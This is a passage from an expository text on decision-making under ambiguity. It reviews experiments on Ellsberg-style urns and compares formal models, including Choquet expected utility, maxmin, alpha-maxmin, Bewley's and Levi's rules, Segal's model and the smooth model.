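| Fox and Tversky | One | $17.94 | $18.42 |
| Fox and Tversky | Both | $24.34 | $14.85 |
| Arlo-Costa and Helzner, version I | One | $15.33 | $5.42 |
| Arlo-Costa and Helzner, version II | One | $13.65 | $6.40 |

In Fox and Tversky's experiment, the gap was $9.49 when students saw both bags and disappeared when they saw only one. *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity* (Dolan and Jones, 2002) reports that a second study, with real money, gave similar results. A third study, which used a version of the three-colour urn, also gave similar results.

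Arlo-Costa and Helzner, by contrast, found a large gap without any comparison, but their experiment has two weaknesses. The prize always depended on drawing a black chip, so a student who suspected that the unknown bag held few black chips had good reason to offer less. They also assigned whole classes, rather than individual students, to each group, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

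Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, reached a conclusion between these two. People still paid less for the unknown bet when they saw it alone, but the difference was larger when they saw both bets. Chow and Sarin call the complete disappearance of the gap fragile. Dolan and Jones tested 93 people on a wider range of probabilities, with a £10 prize and one bet played for real. Their results did not support the hypothesis, but the market experiment in *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* did.

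Fox and Tversky reply to such failures by arguing that someone who sees only the unknown urn may imagine the known one, especially if she has come across the problem before. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any gap in separate evaluation could be due to an imagined comparison.

Comparison also has effects that the hypothesis does not obviously predict. In *An exploratory investigation of the impact of evaluation context on ambiguity aversion*, Güney and Newell (2019) asked 354 people online how much they would pay to bet on a box of 60 balls, again for a $100 prize. The average price for the known box was $25.10 when people saw it alone and $36.60 when they saw it next to the unknown one. It fell to $26.60 when Güney and Newell added three more boxes and gave the probability of each possible colour ratio in them. The price of the unknown box did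 not change significantly. People who saw all five boxes could still compare the known box with the unknown one, so a contrast in knowledge doesn't explain the lower price on its own. In a later experiment, the gap between the known and unknown boxes also shrank when people's knowledge of the added boxes was not between their knowledge of those two.

These findings create a problem for any model that assigns a single value to each act. If a bet on the known urn is worth $25 alone and $37 next to another urn, its value depends on what else is on offer. A model that describes what people do when they see both urns may not predict the price of a bet on one urn alone.

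### Long shots and losses

Attitudes to ambiguity also depend on how likely the event is, and on whether it brings a gain or a loss. The usual summary is a fourfold pattern:

- People avoid ambiguity when a gain is likely.
- They seek it when a gain is unlikely.
- They avoid it when a loss is unlikely.
- They seek it when a loss is likely.

Baillon and colleagues call this the prevailing pattern, citing a 2015 survey by Trautmann and van de Kuilen. They cite that survey and a 2018 study by l'Haridon and colleagues as evidence that Savage's subjective probabilities do not describe how people choose.

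An unpublished experiment by Parayre and Kahneman, reported by Heath and Tversky, illustrates the pattern. Participants chose between a known chance of winning or losing $100 and a range of possible chances around it. The table shows the percentage who preferred the known chance. The others preferred the range or were indifferent.

| Known chance | Range | Winning $100 | Losing $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
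| 7.5% | 0% to 15% | 12% | 66% |
| 50% | 0% to 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 80% to 100% | 50% | 22% |

Most people avoided the ambiguous bet at 50% whether they stood to win or lose, so switching from gains to losses does not always reverse their preference. When the chance of winning was 90%, the preference for the known chance was fairly weak, with 34% choosing the ambiguous bet.

Heath and Tversky doubt that data like these show a preference for ambiguity. People may consider an ambiguous long shot more likely than the known chance that is supposed to match it. Suppose an insurer's best estimate of the risk of a claim is 1%, but she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the true risk is 11%. Her average estimate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. An estimate near zero can be much too low but not much too high, so uncertainty about it tends to raise the average. Uncertainty about an estimate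 near 100% likewise tends to lower the average, because the estimate can be much too high but not much too low.

Heath and Tversky found signs of this when they asked people to imagine being an insurer who had estimated the chance of a defective product at 1%. Of those told to feel confident in the estimate, 45% expected a revised figure to be higher, compared with 75% of those told that they felt considerable uncertainty. When the estimate was 90%, 29% of the confident group and 58% of the uncertain group expected a lower figure. Parayre and Kahneman's subjects also judged the ambiguous event more likely than the known one when probabilities were low, and less likely when they were high.

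Ellsberg's two-colour urn avoids this problem because its colours are symmetrical. We could test long shots similarly with an urn containing balls of ten colours in unknown proportions. Someone who treats the colours alike has no reason to think any of them has more than a 10% chance, so if she preferred a bet on one colour to a known 10% chance, her beliefs would not explain why.

If the pattern reflects a preference, it need not be a preference about the source. Baillon and colleagues attribute it to insensitivity, which can make unlikely gains more attractive and likely gains less attractive even when people have no general liking or dislike for the source. Dolan and Jones make the related point that seeking and aversion should largely cancel out at extreme probabilities, while aversion should dominate at middle ones.

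In the quiz, students avoided betting on the answers they thought least likely to be right, which seems to contradict the fourfold pattern. But they also knew little about those answers, whereas a probability range such as 0% to 15% does not test anyone's knowledge.

### Suspicion, embarrassment and misunderstanding

Simpler explanations might account for some or all of these choices. For example, people may suspect that the experimenter has rigged the unknown urn. Experimenters can address this by letting people choose their colour after someone has filled the urn, as Fox and Tversky did with students in their first study. Güney and Newell did this too, and their game was hypothetical, so they had no money to save by cheating. People who saw both boxes still put a higher price on the known one.

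Neither precaution rules out habitual suspicion. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often knows more than the person taking it, and people may expect the same in an experiment. But suspicion can hardly explain why people preferred betting on lotteries to betting on their own predictions in their weak subject, because Heath and Tversky could not rig football games or a presidential election.

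Another possibility is that people are afraid of looking foolish. Curley, Yates and Abrams found in 1986 that people avoided the unknown urn more strongly when they expected others to see what was in it. But an audience doesn't seem to be necessary. Güney and Newell's participants answered online and nobody drew a ball, so they had little reason to fear embarrassment in front of others. They may still have imagined blaming themselves if they lost.

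People may also misunderstand the task. Güney and Newell asked participants who saw several boxes how many black balls were in the known one, and excluded anyone who answered wrongly or priced a bet at $0 or $100. Their main results were the same with or without these exclusions. Arlo-Costa and Helzner excluded students who gave inconsistent answers, such as offering more for a smaller prize, and the rest still valued the known bag at $13.83 and the unknown one at $6.24 in version I. These checks catch carelessness but may miss subtler mistakes. Someone can count the balls correctly and still not realise that, if she picks the colour herself, she has no reason to expect fewer balls of that colour.

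None of these explanations accounts for all the results, though each may contribute. The urn effect persists with a free choice of colour, an anonymous setting and basic attention checks, at least when people can compare the two urns. It is still unclear how much of the effect remains when they see only one.

### What a model has to fit

Suppose a model describes each person by a single number, the percentage by which she discounts unknown probabilities. A 20% discount gives a matching probability of 0.40 for each colour in the unknown urn, which reasonably describes someone who avoids that urn. But the same discount also gives 0.40 for each side of an evenly matched basketball game, whereas a fan who seeks ambiguity in basketball might have matching probabilities above 0.50 for both sides. A model therefore needs different numbers for different sources.

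A separate discount for each source is still not enough, because the adjustment has to vary with likelihood. With a discount of 20%, the model gives an event that a person considers 10% likely a matching probability of 0.08, but if she follows the fourfold pattern, her matching probability will be above 0.10. Replacing the discount with a bonus could fit this unlikely gain, but the model would then wrongly predict that she seeks ambiguity in likely gains from the same source.

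A model also has to let the preference between sources vary from person to person. When Parayre and Kahneman's subjects could win $100, 60% preferred a known chance of 50% to a completely unknown one, but 26% preferred the unknown chance. In the quiz, 72% of students became more willing to bet on their answers as their confidence rose, but the other 28% did not. A model fitted to the average of such a group may describe few of its members.

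## Weights that do not add up and sets of probabilities

Since the 1980s, decision theorists have built models for agents whose bets fit no single probability measure. Some replace the measure with weights that need not add up, and others with a set of measures. The three-colour urn can illustrate all of them. Suppose an agent knows that red has a chance of 1/3 and thinks the chance of black could be anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2.

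| Bet | Possible chances of $100 | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | exactly 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/6 to 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Red or yellow | 1/2 to 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | exactly 2/3 | 2/3 |

If she ranks the bets by the last column, she prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as Ellsberg's typical respondent does. Ellsberg's rule of averaging the lowest possible chance with the middle one gives the same four numbers. Black's chance can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and moving every chance in that range halfway towards 1/3 narrows the range to between 1/6 and 1/2.

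We can treat the last column as a list of weights or as the worst cases over a set of measures. The choice makes no difference for this urn, but it does for some others.

### Averaging with a capacity

Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, takes the first approach. His weights form a capacity, which assigns 0 to the impossible event, 1 to the certain event, and at least as much to an event as to any event it contains. In our example, black and yellow each have a weight of 1/6, but "black or yellow" has a weight of 2/3, which is 1/3 more than the sum of the two separate weights.

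A bet with one prize is worth the prize's utility times the weight of winning. With several prizes, multiplying the utility of each outcome by the weight of its event and adding up the results can rank a worse act above a better one. For example, an act that yields utility 1 on black, 0.99 on yellow and 0 on red gets a value of 1/6 + 0.99 × 1/6, or about 0.33. An act that yields only 0.9 on "black or yellow" gets 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, although it is worse on both colours.

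Schmeidler avoids this by using an integral named after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet. We order the outcomes from best to worst, with utilities u₁ > u₂ > … > uₙ on events E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ. The value of the act is then

V(f) = u₁v(E₁) + u₂[v(E₁ ∪ E₂) − v(E₁)] + … + uₙ[1 − v(E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ₋₁)].

Each outcome counts for the weight its event adds when joined to the events with better outcomes. In the act above, black still counts for 1/6, but yellow now counts for 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2. The act is worth about 0.66, which is more than 0.6, as it should be. If yellow had the best outcome, it would count for only 1/6, so how much a colour counts depends on where its outcome ranks. When v is an ordinary probability measure, rank makes no difference and the formula reduces to expected utility.

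Schmeidler's model, Choquet expected utility, uses a weaker version of the independence axiom. Its acts can yield lotteries as well as fixed outcomes, so we can mix two acts. To mix them evenly, we draw the ball and then toss a fair coin to decide which act's outcome the agent gets. Under full independence, mixing f and g with the same act h never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

Our agent violates this. She prefers the bet on red to the bet on black, but suppose we mix each of them evenly with a bet on yellow:

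- Red mixed with yellow gives an even chance of $100 on "red or yellow", worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- Black mixed with yellow gives an even chance of $100 on "black or yellow", worth 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

The order has reversed because the bets on black and yellow hedge each other. Together they give her the same chance whichever of the two colours comes up.

Schmeidler therefore requires independence only where hedging is impossible. Two acts are comonotonic if no state is strictly better than another under one act and strictly worse under the other. The bets on black and yellow are not comonotonic, because black is better than yellow under the first bet and worse under the second. Comonotonic independence applies the independence axiom only when f, g and h are pairwise comonotonic. Machina and Siniscalchi explain that this axiom, together with a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, monotonicity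 and at least one strict preference, characterises Choquet expected utility. The agent's choices determine her capacity uniquely. Gilboa derived the same kind of representation in Savage's framework, which doesn't need lotteries with objective probabilities.

### Taking the worst case over a set

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that someone facing the unknown urn has too little information to settle on one probability measure. She therefore considers a set C of measures and values each act by its lowest expected utility:

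W(f) = min Σ P(s)u(f(s)), where the minimum is over all P in C.

This is the maxmin rule. It resembles a rule that Abraham Wald proposed for statistical decisions in 1950, and Gilboa and Schmeidler see their axioms as a foundation for Wald's rule.

The worst case depends on the bet. It is a 1/6 chance of black when the agent bets on black, and a 1/2 chance of black when she bets on "red or yellow". She acts as if black were less likely when she bets on it than when she bets against it, which no single probability measure can reproduce.

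Many other sets produce Ellsberg's pattern. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that a set does so if every measure in it gives red a probability of 1/3 and the probability of black ranges from below 1/3 to above it. With the full range from 0 to 2/3, however, a bet on black is worth nothing, and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth no more than a bet on red alone. A narrower set avoids these extreme values.

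Gilboa and Schmeidler replace full independence with two conditions:

- Certainty independence requires that mixing two acts with the same constant act never changes which the agent prefers.
- Uncertainty aversion requires that if she finds two acts equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Our agent satisfies the second condition when she values bets on black and yellow at 1/6 each and an even mixture of them at 1/3. The first seems reasonable because a constant act can't hedge anything, and Gilboa and Schmeidler add that mixtures with a constant act are easier to picture. With the usual background axioms, these conditions are equivalent to the maxmin rule. If the agent isn't indifferent between all acts, they identify a unique set C that is closed and contains every average of its members.

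Certainty independence does not let attitudes to ambiguity vary with the stakes. But mixing with a constant can shrink the stakes, and Machina and Siniscalchi note that people might care less about ambiguity when less depends on it. A later model, by Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, allows for this by adding a penalty c(P) to the expected utility under each measure P and minimising the sum over all measures. The maxmin rule is the special case in which the penalty is zero for measures in C and infinite for all others.

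### When the two models disagree

A capacity is convex if v(E ∪ F) + v(E ∩ F) ≥ v(E) + v(F) for all events E and F. Schmeidler showed that a Choquet agent satisfies uncertainty aversion exactly when her capacity is convex. In that case, the Choquet formula gives the same values as the maxmin rule over all the measures that give every event at least as much weight as the capacity does. In our example, those are the measures we started with, so the two models agree on every bet on the urn.

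Gilboa and Schmeidler warn that this doesn't hold for every set. Suppose an agent knows that another urn has twice as many black balls as yellow ones and that at least 40% of its balls are red. An act is worth 1 on yellow, 0.5 on red and 0 on black. In the worst case, 40% of the balls are red, 40% black and 20% yellow, so the maxmin value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4.

If we reduce her set to a capacity, yellow and "red or yellow" each get their lowest chance, 0 and 0.6. The Choquet value is then 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This value corresponds to an urn that is 60% red and 40% black with no yellow balls, which she knows is impossible. The capacity keeps only the lowest chance of each event, so it loses the two-to-one ratio between black and yellow.

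Choquet expected utility is also more flexible than the maxmin rule because its capacity need not be convex, which lets it represent someone who seeks ambiguity. The maxmin rule can't do this because the lowest probabilities it uses for an event and its complement never sum to more than 1.

### Mixing the worst case with the best

A common generalisation gives some weight to the best case. If α is the weight on the worst case, the value of an act is

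α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

The α-maxmin rule can fit part of the gains side of the fourfold pattern. Suppose an urn holds balls of ten colours in unknown proportions, and the agent thinks the chance of drawing any given colour could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55. With α = 3/4, a bet on one colour is worth 3/4 × 0.05 + 1/4 × 0.55 = 0.175, so she prefers it to a known 10% chance. A bet on any nine colours has a chance from 0.45 to 0.95 and is worth 0.575, so she strongly prefers a known 90% chance. Under the pure maxmin rule, the bet on one colour would be worth only 0.05, and she would prefer the known 10% chance.

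If we read α as the agent's attitude to ambiguity and C as her beliefs, her choices may not separate the two. A second agent, who accepts the full range from 0 to 2/3 for black in the three-colour urn and has α = 3/4, values a bet on black at 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 and one on "red or yellow" at 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. We got the same values from the narrower range and the pure maxmin rule, and the two agents agree on every other act that depends on this urn. Yet the first agent has narrow beliefs and considers only the worst case, while the second has no idea about the ratio of black to yellow and is less pessimistic. Machina and Siniscalchi report a similar example from Siniscalchi, and add that no general characterisation of the mixed rule in terms of choices is available.

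### Leaving some bets unranked

The economist Truman Bewley uses a set of measures without requiring a complete ranking. Under his unanimity rule, an agent prefers f to g if and only if f has the higher expected utility under every measure in the set. For example, our agent prefers "black or yellow" to black, because "black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance and black has at most 1/2. But she cannot rank red against black, because red is better under the measures that put the chance of black below 1/3 and worse under those that put it above 1/3.

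She cannot rank Ellsberg's other pair either. Yellow cancels out, so under each measure the advantage of "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" is P(black) − P(red). The unanimity rule therefore satisfies the sure-thing principle (P2) but does not provide the complete ranking required by P1. The Choquet and maxmin agents keep the complete ranking and give up P2.

Being unable to rank two bets is different from being indifferent between them. If we raise the utility of the prize on black to 1.1, an indifferent agent would now prefer black. Our agent gives that bet an expected utility between about 0.18 and 0.55, which still extends below and above 1/3, so she still cannot rank the bets.

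She still has to choose something, though. Bewley suggests that she keeps her current option unless another is better under every measure. An agent who already owned either the bet on black or the bet on red would therefore keep it. Ellsberg's respondents owned neither. For them, the unanimity rule permits both the typical choices and the opposite ones, so it doesn't explain why the typical choices are more common.

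The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that applies to a whole menu of options. An option passes his first test if at least one measure in the set gives it the highest expected utility on the menu, ties included. If several options pass, the agent may use a second test, such as how secure each one is. In each of Ellsberg's pairs, both bets pass the first test. If our agent measures security by lowest expected utility, she chooses red from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second.

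### What larger menus reveal

Levi's rule gives a choice function, which lists the acceptable options in every menu. We can't always recover this list from choices between pairs of options. Suppose our agent can have $20 for certain, which has a utility of 0.3 for her, or bet on black, or bet on yellow. The table shows the expected utility of each option for three possible chances of black.

| Option | Black 1/6 | Black 1/3 | Black 1/2 |
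|---|---|---|---|
| $20 for certain | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bet on black | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Bet on yellow | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

In a choice between the $20 and just one of the bets, both options pass Levi's first test. When all three are available, the $20 fails, because under every measure at least one of the bets is worth at least 1/3. Neither bet beats the $20 under every measure, so pairwise preferences alone give no reason to reject it.

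Choice functions can also reveal more about what the agent believes. Suppose she learns that the chance of black is either exactly 1/6 or exactly 1/2. Her unanimous preferences between pairs stay the same, because expected utility is linear in the chance of black, so an act that is better at both ends is better everywhere in between. Now suppose a sure amount worth 0.4 replaces the $20. If every chance between 1/6 and 1/2 is possible, the sure amount passes the test because it is the best option at 1/3. If only the two ends are possible, it fails because one of the bets is worth 0.5 at each end.

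Because of this sensitivity to the menu, adding an option can, oddly, change which of the original options our agent picks. In a choice between the $20 and a bet on black, the agent takes the $20 because it is more secure. Once we add a bet on yellow, the $20 fails the first test, and the agent may bet on black instead. A maxmin agent would take the $20 from both menus, since 0.3 is more than 1/6.

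One defence of Levi's rule is that the third option changes the situation. With both bets available, she could toss a coin to decide which colour to back, and before the toss this plan has an expected utility of 1/3 whatever the chance of black. The plan is better than the $20 under every measure, so if we count it as an option, the unanimity rule rejects the $20 too. The defence is less convincing once the coin has landed, because she then holds an ordinary bet on one colour.

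### From unanimity to the worst case

Incomplete preferences and the maxmin rule can describe the same person. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives an agent two rankings, one objective and one subjective. A choice is objectively rational if she can convince others that she is right to make it, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that she is wrong. Under the paper's axioms, a single set of probability measures and a single utility function represent both rankings. The objective ranking follows the unanimity rule, and the subjective ranking follows the maxmin rule.

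We can get from one to the other by supposing that she needs a complete ranking and makes two commitments. She keeps every preference that unanimity gives her, and when unanimity cannot rank an uncertain act against a sure outcome, she chooses the sure outcome. The bet on black is better under every measure than any sure outcome worth less than 1/6, so she prefers the bet. If the sure outcome is worth slightly more than 1/6, unanimity either favours it or gives no ranking, so she chooses it. The bet is therefore worth exactly 1/6 to her, which is its lowest expected utility.

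An agent may therefore follow the maxmin rule without expecting the worst. She may want a reason that would convince anyone before she gives up something certain. But this result depends heavily on the second commitment. If she favoured the uncertain act whenever unanimity gave no verdict, she would, by the same argument, value the bet on black at 1/2, its highest expected utility.

### The number of weights

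Critics can object that a capacity fits Ellsberg's choices too easily because it has so many free weights. Ten states form 1,024 events. The impossible event must have weight 0 and the certain event weight 1, which leaves 1,022 weights to choose. A probability measure on ten states has only 9 free values, because the tenth probability follows from the others. For the three-colour urn, a capacity has 6 free weights and a probability measure has 2. A set of measures can be even harder to specify, since it may have any number of corners.

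The weights are constrained, because an event can't weigh less than any event it contains. We can measure each weight with a bet for a single prize. If the agent maximises expected utility when the chances are known, the weight of an event is its matching probability. Six such measurements fix the whole capacity for our urn. The Choquet formula then predicts how she values every act with three different outcomes, and those predictions could easily turn out to be wrong.

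With ten states, the model requires 1,022 measurements, more than anyone is likely to make, so in practice it needs further restrictions. Source functions provide one kind of restriction by building each source's weights from a probability measure and a single curve.

### Machina's bets with several outcomes

Ellsberg's bets have only two outcomes, so they can't test how the Choquet formula combines more than two. Machina (2009), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms*, devised examples that can. Machina and Siniscalchi give a version with 101 balls, of which 50 are red or black and 51 are green or yellow, but the ratio within each group is unknown.

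| Act | Red | Black | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $45 | $45 | $40 | $40 |
| B | $45 | $40 | $45 | $40 |
| C | $1,000 | $45 | $40 | $0 |
| D | $1,000 | $40 | $45 | $0 |

A gives a chance of exactly 50/101 of $45. The chance with B is unknown, though slightly higher on average if the agent treats the colours within each group alike. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may well prefer A. C and D differ less in ambiguity, since the chances of $1,000 and of $0 are unknown in both. She may then prefer D, because it pays the $45 on green, which belongs to the slightly larger group.

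Choquet expected utility does not allow this combination. If we set u($0) = 0 and add up the utility gained at each step from the worst outcome to the best, we get

V(C) = u($40)v(not yellow) + [u($45) − u($40)]v(red or black) + [u($1,000) − u($45)]v(red)

V(D) = u($40)v(not yellow) + [u($45) − u($40)]v(red or green) + [u($1,000) − u($45)]v(red).

The first and last terms are the same, so

V(C) − V(D) = [u($45) − u($40)] × [v(red or black) − v(red or green)].

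V(A) − V(B) equals V(C) − V(D), so an agent who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D, whatever her capacity and utilities. Going from the first pair to the second raises the outcome on red, already one of the best, and lowers the outcome on yellow, already one of the worst. These changes do not alter the relative rank of black and green, and in such cases the Choquet model satisfies the sure-thing principle. Machina objects that people may violate the principle here for much the same reason as in Ellsberg's problem.

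Some models that don't use capacities face the same difficulty. Machina and Siniscalchi cite Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido, who found that similar examples also conflict with standard versions of the maxmin rule. However, Dillenberger and Segal (2015), in *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples*, show that a model that treats an ambiguous bet as a lottery over lotteries can accommodate such examples.

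However, intuitions about these bets can be wrong. In another example, each urn has one red ball and two that are black or white in an unknown ratio. Let $c be the sum the agent finds as good as a 50% chance of $100, so that the utility of $c is 1/2.

| Urn | Red | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $c |
| II | $0 | $c | $100 |

If n of the two unknown balls are white, the expected utility is 1/3 + n/6 for both urns. A maxmin agent must therefore be indifferent between them, as must a Choquet agent who values each possible composition by its expected utility. Machina thought that people might mind ambiguity less among the better outcomes, which would favour the second urn. *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes* (Chen and Schonger, 2014) reports three experiments on an example of this kind. The subjects were not indifferent, which counts against the models, but contrary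 to Machina's prediction they preferred to have the ambiguity among the worse outcomes.

Laeven and Stadje (2023), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, point out that both models, as usually formulated, reduce to expected utility when probabilities are known, so they can't represent Allais's choices. Their own theory adds a curve that transforms known probabilities.

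### Weights without named sources

A capacity can record a preference for the known urn by giving each colour a weight of 0.5 there and 0.4 in the unknown urn. But it doesn't identify the two colours in the unknown urn as events from one source, so a weight of 0.4 for "unknown red" still allows a weight of 0.1 or 0.9 for "unknown black". The weights describe how the agent's choices depend on the source once we have measured that dependence, but they don't explain it or help us predict her bets on other events from that source.

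One reply is that a representation doesn't have to explain anything. Savage's probability measure doesn't explain why someone expects rain either. But once we know how she bets on rain, we can at least use the measure to work out how she must bet against it.

We may not be able to tell from the weights whether ambiguity is involved. If an urn holds one ball of each of three colours, the Allais agent who squares her probabilities gives each colour a weight of 1/9 and any two colours together a weight of 4/9. An agent who follows the maxmin rule and thinks each colour's chance could be anywhere from 1/9 to 5/9 values every act on an urn of unknown composition in the same way, even though the Allais agent is distorting chances she knows. Machina and Siniscalchi use a similar case to explain a disagreement over definitions. Epstein classifies preferences like these as neutral towards ambiguity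 because a probability measure fits them, while Ghirardato and Marinacci classify them as ambiguity averse because they depart from expected utility.

Epstein also showed that a convex capacity, which Schmeidler used to define uncertainty aversion, need not produce Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose an agent gives red a weight of 1/12, black and yellow 1/6 each, "black or yellow" 1/3, and each of the other two pairs 1/2. This capacity is convex, but she prefers black to red and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", the reverse of the typical choices. This can happen because the definition depends only on the weights, and not on the fact that red is the colour with a known chance.

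Bets that combine two sources of uncertainty create a further problem. In an example from Machina and Siniscalchi, someone tosses a slightly bent coin and draws from an urn that holds one ball, either black or white.

| | Heads, black | Heads, white | Tails, black | Tails, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet I | +$8,000 | $0 | −$8,000 | $0 |
| Bet II | $0 | $0 | −$8,000 | +$8,000 |

If the ball is black, Bet I wins or loses depending on the coin. If the coin lands tails, Bet II wins or loses depending on the ball. Someone who dislikes ambiguity would presumably prefer to rely on the coin. But both bets lose when the ball is black and the coin lands tails, and each wins in a single state. If she gives the two winning states the same weight, the Choquet formula gives the bets the same value.

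The maxmin rule can give the two bets different values. Suppose the chance of heads is between 0.49 and 0.51, the chance of a white ball is anywhere from 0 to 1, and the coin and the ball are independent. Let the utilities of winning and losing be 1 and −1. The worst case for Bet I is a black ball and a coin that lands heads 49% of the time, which gives 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. The worst case for Bet II is a black ball and a coin that lands tails 51% of the time, which gives −0.51. A capacity made from the lowest chance of each event gives both bets a value of −0.51, because it does not capture that heads and tails remain about equally likely when the ball is black.

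The maxmin rule does worse with the basketball fan who avoids Ellsberg's unknown urn. Her matching probabilities for the two sides of an even game might both be 0.55, but the lowest probabilities that a set of measures gives the two sides cannot sum to more than 1, so no set fits. Including the best case doesn't help if α is 3/4 for every source, because the two values still can't sum to more than 1. We would need one α for the urn and another for basketball, and therefore a way to specify which events belong to which source. A capacity can give both sides of the game a weight of 0.55, but only because its weights have so few constraints.

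Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, build into the model one source of events with known probabilities, and the capacity must agree with those probabilities. The weight of any other event is its matching probability. A separate curve describes how the agent distorts known probabilities, so the model can represent Allais's choices as well as Ellsberg's. But it doesn't divide the remaining events into sources, so it still groups basketball games with unknown urns.

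## Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

Someone who doesn't know what the unknown urn holds may still have beliefs about it. She might think that every number of red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely, or that a roughly even split is more likely than a lopsided one. For her, a bet on the urn is a lottery with two stages. The first determines the urn's composition, and the second is a draw whose odds depend on that composition.

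Suppose she thinks the urn is either 25% or 75% red, with a probability of 1/2 each. If she multiplies out the chances, red has a probability of

1/2 × 0.25 + 1/2 × 0.75 = 1/2.

This step relies on the reduction of compound lotteries, the assumption that a lottery over lotteries is worth the same as the single lottery we get by multiplying out the chances. A bet on red is then the same lottery with either urn, so she has no reason to prefer the known one. Whatever she believes about the unknown urn, reduction leaves her with a single probability for red, and no single probability fits Ellsberg's choices. A two-stage model can therefore produce those choices only if the agent does not reduce compound lotteries.

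### Segal: the same distortion twice

In 1987, the economist Uzi Segal proposed a model in which the agent works backwards, as Halevy (2007) explains in *Ellsberg Revisited*. The agent first values the draw under each possible composition and replaces it with the sum of money she finds equally good. She then values the first stage as a lottery over those sums. At both stages she distorts the probabilities with the same curve, much as the Allais agent does.

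The Allais agent who squares her probabilities could never prefer the known urn for both colours when she treated each bet as a single lottery. If she treats the unknown urn as a two-stage lottery, she can. Let the prize have utility 1. A bet on red is worth 0.25² = 0.0625 if the urn is 25% red and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it is 75% red. She is sure of at least 0.0625 and has an even chance of 0.5 more, so the whole bet is worth

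0.0625 + 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.1875.

The bet on black is worth the same, while each bet on the known urn is worth 0.5² = 0.25. A bet with a known chance of winning of about 0.433 would be as good as a bet on the unknown urn, because 0.433² is about 0.1875.

The agent dislikes the unknown urn only because she distorts chances twice instead of once. Nothing in this calculation refers to unknown odds. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* (Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti) quotes Segal's conclusion that risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are "two sides of the same coin". Segal's theorem also requires some conditions on the shape of the curve, which squaring satisfies.

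### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep expected utility for the draw. The agent works out the expected utility of an act under each probability measure π that she thinks possible, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages:

V(f) = Σ μ(π) φ(Σ π(s)u(f(s))).

Here μ(π) is her degree of belief that π is the right measure. If φ is a straight line, the formula gives the same ranking as reduction. If φ is concave (it flattens out as it rises), a bad composition lowers her valuation more than an equally good one raises it, so she is averse to ambiguity.

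Let φ be the square root, and let the urn again be 25% or 75% red with equal probability. A bet on red has an expected utility of 0.25 or 0.75, so

V = 1/2 × √0.25 + 1/2 × √0.75 = 0.683.

A known chance p has a value of √p, so the bet is as good as a known chance of 0.683², or about 0.467. The same is true of the bet on black, and she prefers the known urn both times.

The model also fits the three-colour urn. If the chance of black is equally likely to be 1/6 or 1/2, a bet on black is as good, under the square root, as a known chance of 0.311, compared with 1/3 for red. A bet on "red or yellow" is as good as a known chance of 0.656, compared with 2/3 for "black or yellow".

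The main attraction of the smooth model is that it separates what the agent believes, described by μ, from how she feels about not knowing more, described by φ. The α-maxmin rule did not separate the two. Klibanoff and colleagues note that the ordinary maxmin rule is a limiting case of the smooth model, in which ambiguity aversion becomes infinite. For example, with φ(x) = −e^(−ax), the bet on red is as good as a known chance of 0.319 when a is 10 and 0.257 when a is 100. This equivalent chance approaches the worst case of 0.25 as a grows.

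The two models differ over small stakes. Suppose tickets cost 45 cents and pay $1 if a ball from the unknown urn is red. A maxmin agent who considers shares of red from 25% to 75% won't buy any, because in the worst case a ticket is worth only 25 cents. She won't sell any either, because in the worst case she would pay out 75 cents on average. An agent with a smooth φ will buy at least a few. Her φ is almost straight over the small range of outcomes involved, so she values each ticket at close to its average of 50 cents.

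The smooth model does no better than maxmin on one of Machina's examples, a pair of urns with prizes of $100, $c and $0. Every composition gives both urns the same expected utility, so the smooth model requires indifference between them whatever μ and φ are. Chen and Schonger's subjects were not indifferent. Segal's model allows a preference because its agent doesn't use expected utility to evaluate the draw.

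### A separate utility for each source

We can also read φ as a difference between two utility functions for money. Suppose the agent is risk-neutral about the draw, so a $100 bet on red is worth $25 to her if the urn is 25% red and $75 if it is 75% red. She uses a square-root utility for uncertainty about the composition. An even chance of $25 or $75 is then worth $46.65 to her, while a bet on the known urn is worth $50, because she is more averse to risk about what is in the urn than to risk about which ball comes out.

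Haluk Ergin and Faruk Gul build a similar idea into the states of the world in their model. Halevy illustrates it with one urn that holds a red ball and a black ball, and another that holds either two red balls or two black balls.

| | Second urn all red | Second urn all black |
|---|---|---|
| Red from first urn | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Black from first urn | 1/4 | 1/4 |

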